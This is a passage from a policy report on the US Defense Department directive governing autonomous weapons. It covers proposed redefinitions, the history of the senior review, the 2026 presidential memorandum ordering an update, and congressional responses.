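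Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make a more ambitious proposal in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). They would define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits inside a munition or commands munitions from elsewhere. They observe that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by its function, selecting and engaging targets, but that people still picture a drone or a missile. In their view, the important decisions are moving to the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons to them.

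Bondar and Mande rely mainly on evidence from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. A single strike by a small piloted drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types, and coordinates them through software called Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map. Bondar and Mande expect such software to take over more of the work because too few people are available to do it.

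Their evidence is stronger on coordination than on autonomous killing. Delta shares data, prevents collisions between drones and analyses video, but they write that software that makes decisions across the whole process, from detection to attack, will come "eventually". They are also inconsistent about the drones themselves, writing that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and later that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Tan cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that one Russian drone, the V2U, can select and attack targets without an operator.

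The existing directive may already cover the case that worries these analysts most. If software picked a target and sent a missile to destroy it without human intervention, the missile could not count as semi-autonomous, because no human operator selected the target. Unless another exemption applied, it would need the senior review. The difficulty is deciding what the reviewers should examine. Because the directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", a programme could present the missile for review and treat the targeting software as ordinary command equipment. The CSIS proposal would rule out that argument.

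It would also have a drawback that Bondar and Mande, who want the military to adopt autonomy faster, do not consider. Targeting software might direct dozens of kinds of weapons and change every few weeks. Under the rule on modified weapons, a substantial change to its algorithms or targets could send it back to the three reviewers.

Neither the directive nor the proposed definition deals well with software that only recommends targets. If a person approves each strike, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, even if that person accepts every recommendation within seconds. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), Jordan Schneider introduces an interview with Horowitz by suggesting that the real risk is "less about killer drones and more about generals over-trusting their dashboards". Tan raises a similar problem with "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI systems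 that plan and carry out multi-step tasks and propose courses of action to commanders. He thinks it is unclear which of the directive's categories such systems fit.

Bondar and Mande come closer to covering these systems when they write that the directive should apply to any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This wording is much broader than their formal definition and could include a program that ranks intelligence reports. The senior review would then need a different test from the one it uses now.

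### What would settle the disagreements

The department's records could help settle whether the procedure restrains autonomous weapons or enables them. They could show whether reviewers have rejected weapons or required redesigns, and whether projects that stalled under the 2012 text went ahead after 2023. Refusals and costly redesigns would count against Klare's reading, while quick approvals of stalled projects would support it. The records would need to include the working group's advice and the documented exemptions, since a programme might change its design or give up before formally seeking approval. Even complete records would not settle whether the United States should have more of these weapons.

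The reviewers' reasons for their decisions would be the most useful evidence in the dispute over "appropriate" judgment. A flexible standard can still constrain officials if they sometimes find that a design falls short of it and they treat similar weapons alike. Exercises could also test the standard by measuring whether operators of supervised weapons notice a mistaken attack in time to stop it. If reviewers approved weapons whose operators regularly failed that test, Human Rights Watch would have good grounds for saying that the standard means little.

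The argument over what to regulate depends on where mistakes begin. Investigators of mistaken strikes could record whether the error came from the weapon's seeker, the software that proposed the target, or a person who approved the proposal without checking it. Militaries could also log how often operators reject the software's recommendations, and whether they catch the mistaken ones. If most errors began in the seeker, the directive's focus on the weapon would look right. If most began in software that directs weapons without a person's approval, that would favour the CSIS definition. If most came from people carelessly approving bad recommendations, preventing them would require rules that neither the directive nor the CSIS definition contains.

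## The senior review in practice and the 2026 order to update the directive

The public record of the senior review consists mainly of short answers from officials to reporters and campaigners. Those answers suggest that, up to 2022, no weapon had completed the review. Since January 2023, officials have declined to say whether any has.

### The record up to January 2023

In March 2019, more than six years after Carter signed the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Human Rights Watch quotes the statement in its 2023 analysis. The spokesperson was reporting only the department's own judgment that no weapon had met the conditions for review, which does not rule out that a weapon met them without anyone noticing.

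The Congressional Research Service first issued its brief on autonomous weapons in the same month. As quoted by Human Rights Watch, the service found that no weapon system was "known to have gone through" the review, because the United States was "not currently known to be developing" lethal autonomous weapons. The finding covered only what was publicly known, so it does not rule out a secret review.

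In 2022, according to FedScoop, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the complete review process. He was in charge of the policy at the time, so he should have known. The word "complete" might allow for the possibility that a weapon had obtained only the first approval, but Allen, a former senior AI official at the Pentagon, wrote for CSIS the same year that nobody in the department had even tried to go through the process. Together, the two accounts make it likely that no weapon went through the review in the directive's first decade.

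Official answers about the review changed when the revised directive came out. On 30 January 2023, five days after Hicks signed it, campaigners asked an unnamed defence official whether any weapon had gone through the review under the 2012 text. The official said the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to see whether they needed review, but that he could not comment on individual systems.

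The refusal to comment is poor evidence that a review had taken place, even though a simple no would have matched the earlier statements. If officials said no whenever it was true and declined to comment otherwise, every refusal would reveal a review. A department that expected to start reviewing weapons therefore had good reason to stop answering altogether.

### Why no weapon seems to have reached the reviewers

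The simplest explanation is that the US military had no weapon that needed the review. The autonomous weapons it openly acknowledges are mostly old and defensive. In 2023, Hicks gave Aegis destroyers and the ship- and ground-based versions of the Phalanx as examples, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The exemption for supervised defence covered these systems.

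Newer AI mostly assisted people, as Bajak reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (2023) for the Associated Press. The Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects. Many were still in testing, so they may not have reached the stage of the first approval. "There's no AI running around on its own," said Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University.

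This explanation depends on how the department categorized its weapons. A generous reading of the 2012 rules on target groups and homing missiles could have exempted a borderline weapon from senior review without making the spokesperson's 2019 statement inaccurate. No public evidence shows whether the department read the rules that way.

Programmes may also have avoided the review because they mistook it for a ban or did not know how to start it. Pelini's mistake shows that such confusion existed, and Breaking Defense (2023) described the original process as "amorphous". But nobody has publicly named a weapon that a programme dropped or redesigned because of it.

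Ordinary procurement troubles could have had the same effect. Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, describe several "valleys of death" where promising military projects stall: between research and advanced development, between a prototype and an established programme, and between that programme and mass production. Hicks's team counted more than 40 barriers to innovation, and she and Sherman blame, among other things, late budgets, slow adoption of software and high hurdles for new suppliers. They add that the same problems affected uncrewed and autonomous systems. The two senior approvals fall close to these transitions, so a drone project that ran out of money at one of them would leave the same public record as one whose managers feared the directive.

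The remaining possibility is that some weapons should have gone through the review and did not, or went through it in secret. Scharre pointed out that before 2023, nothing in the acquisition process prompted officials to ask whether a weapon needed the review. Human Rights Watch also found it unclear who was responsible for deciding. It mentions an older case in which critics complained that early armed drones had escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. Those drones had remote pilots, so the case is not evidence that an autonomous weapon went unreviewed.

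A secret review before 2022 is harder to believe. It would mean that the spokesperson in 2019 and Horowitz in 2022 gave misleading answers when they could have declined to comment, as officials did later.

The best-supported explanation for the first decade is a lack of weapons that needed review. Confusion probably contributed, but outsiders can't easily tell how much, because it could have produced the same result. A manager who kept a person in every targeting decision just to avoid review would have built a semi-autonomous weapon, and the department would have correctly recorded that it needed no review.

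### Replicator and the years since 2023

In late August 2023, Hicks announced the Replicator initiative, a plan to field several thousand cheap, expendable drones and other uncrewed systems within two years. It was intended to keep pace with China and to help new technology move from prototype to mass production. Bajak reported that the initiative would probably speed up hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to put on weapons.

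Replicator did not necessarily require any senior reviews. Hicks said that its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapon systems, and the directive's categories support that distinction. The military could field thousands of drones without senior review if they were unarmed or attacked only targets that operators had selected. Hicks and Sherman think the initiative's approach and funding have continued under the Trump administration, although its leaders and labels have changed.

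DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon several times in 2023 whether any weapon had entered the new process. In September, a spokesperson said the department was "always evaluating potential systems" to see which reviews they needed, but could not discuss any particular weapon. The site asked again and got the same answer, with no explanation. In November, a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether any fully autonomous weapon was under formal assessment.

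At a conference in August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy went further, telling DefenseScoop, "We have started that process," and adding that the details were "not unclassified". This is the strongest public sign that reviews have begun, but the expert could have meant only that the working group had started advising programmes, not that the three reviewers were considering a weapon.

Little more has come out since then. The March 2026 brief by the Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons. The brief omits the earlier finding that no weapon is known to have gone through the review, but it gives no reason, so the omission is not evidence that a review took place. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons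 policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. None of these statements names a weapon that passed or failed the review, or discloses a waiver.

### What the department must tell Congress

Congress has added reporting duties in three successive defence authorization acts, the annual laws that set military policy. The Congressional Research Service summarises them as follows:

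- **Changes to the directive.** Under the act for fiscal year 2024, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, describe it and explain the reasons.
- **Approvals and deployments.** The act for 2025 requires a "comprehensive report" every year, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- **Waivers.** The act for 2026 requires the notice of waivers described earlier. It also adds legal reviews to the annual report, according to AGORA.

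The annual report matters most for the record of reviews, because it should tell the committees whether the department has approved any lethal autonomous weapons. Members of Congress may therefore already know what officials have refused to tell reporters. The Service's summary does not mention any requirement to publish the report.

The report is less useful for finding weapons that the department overlooked. If officials classify a borderline weapon as semi-autonomous, they have no reason to list it. A report on approvals could also leave out weapons that reviewers rejected or programmes withdrew, and those cases would be the best evidence that the review restrains anyone.

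### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. (The Secretary of War is the Secretary of Defense; a September 2025 order lets the department use "Department of War" as a second name.) The department must also now review the directive every year instead of every ten years.

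The memorandum leaves the content of the update almost entirely open. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and must fit the memorandum's general policy on AI. The memorandum does not mention the senior review, the exemptions or human judgment over the use of force.

The White House gives two main reasons for that policy. It blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and it warns that competitors are building autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the national security agencies face "surging demand" for AI.

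The complaint about bureaucracy is hard to apply to the senior review. If no weapon went through the review before 2023, it cannot have directly delayed any before then. It could have slowed the military by discouraging programmes that would have needed it, but the administration's case against it would be much stronger with an example.

The general policy could justify either a lighter or a heavier review. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapt commercial and open-source AI, but it also requires AI systems to be rigorously tested, reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. If the department applied that definition to every weapon in flight, the rule would be stricter than the 2023 text, which allows autonomous weapons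 to operate without supervision. A looser reading is more likely, requiring only that the department track a weapon's results and withdraw it if it performed badly.

The policy also requires that no company be able to disable or alter an AI system the military depends on. This requirement is relevant to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The directive could not provide the assurance about autonomous weapons, because it lets senior officials approve them.

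Other parts of the memorandum may affect reviews as much as the new wording does. By 3 October, the department and the intelligence agencies had to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Both could make it quicker to produce the evidence reviewers need. A classified annex was due on the same day as the updated directive, so some of the new policy may never become public.

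### How Washington responded

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He asked for answers by 26 June to six questions:

1. How will the updated directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or by AI systems that recommend targets?
2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to allied territory?
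3. How does it balance rapid adoption against the risk that an adversary will manipulate a weapon into causing such an incident?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
5. Do allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory, and how often?
6. Who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon body, have staff for it?

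The questions have a military justification as well as a humanitarian one. American forces depend on bases and overflight rights in other countries. If an autonomous weapon killed local civilians or allied troops, the host government might restrict those rights. An adversary would then have a reason to provoke such an accident, and a weapon fielded after hurried testing would be easier to manipulate.

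The argument depends on the update weakening the tests, which the memorandum does not order. But a 90-day deadline left little time to study the effects of any change, and Gallego was right to ask about them before the new text came out. He did not ask how many weapons had gone through the senior review or received a waiver, which would have shown how much the existing safeguards were being used.

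Advocacy groups disagreed about the memorandum as a whole. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, issued a favourable statement, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, in which Rocco counted the update of the directive among the measures that would modernise defence institutions.

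By July, a Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Committee approval alone does not bind the department. But if Congress enacted such rules, the Pentagon could not remove them in an annual revision, whereas it can remove the directive's own safeguards that way.

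### No new text by December 2026

No updated directive had come to light by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so there are no new review rules to compare with those of 2023. On 13 August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the text of 25 January 2023 with no amendments. On 23 September, almost three weeks after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the existing senior review as current policy.

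The department may be late. The memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so missing the deadline has no legal penalty. The department could also have issued a replacement without publicity, but the official list includes the titles of many restricted and classified directives, so even a restricted replacement would probably appear there. Congress should know whether the department met the deadline, because the 2024 act would then have required it to notify the defence committees by 3 October.

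When the update does appear, it may be modest, since the memorandum sets no minimum for how much must change.

The department also has plans that could give the reviewers more work. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone efforts, with an initial capability due by 1 October 2027, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

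Wood and Hamilton doubt that cutting bureaucracy would make reviews much faster. Weapons that use machine learning benefit from retraining on new battlefield data, but even a small change to the data can alter their behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. Testing one version can take longer than building the next. If reviewers look at a weapon only when it is ready to deploy, any defect they find may force engineers to rework every later version built on it.

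They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that evidence for the review accumulates while engineers are still designing the weapon. This would address the delay in gathering evidence, which removing a signature would not. The advisers could also warn a company early that a change was large enough to need new approvals under the 2023 rule on modified weapons. But companies would decide when to consult the advisers and could keep them away from awkward problems, so the three reviewers would still need test results that did not depend on the company's choices.
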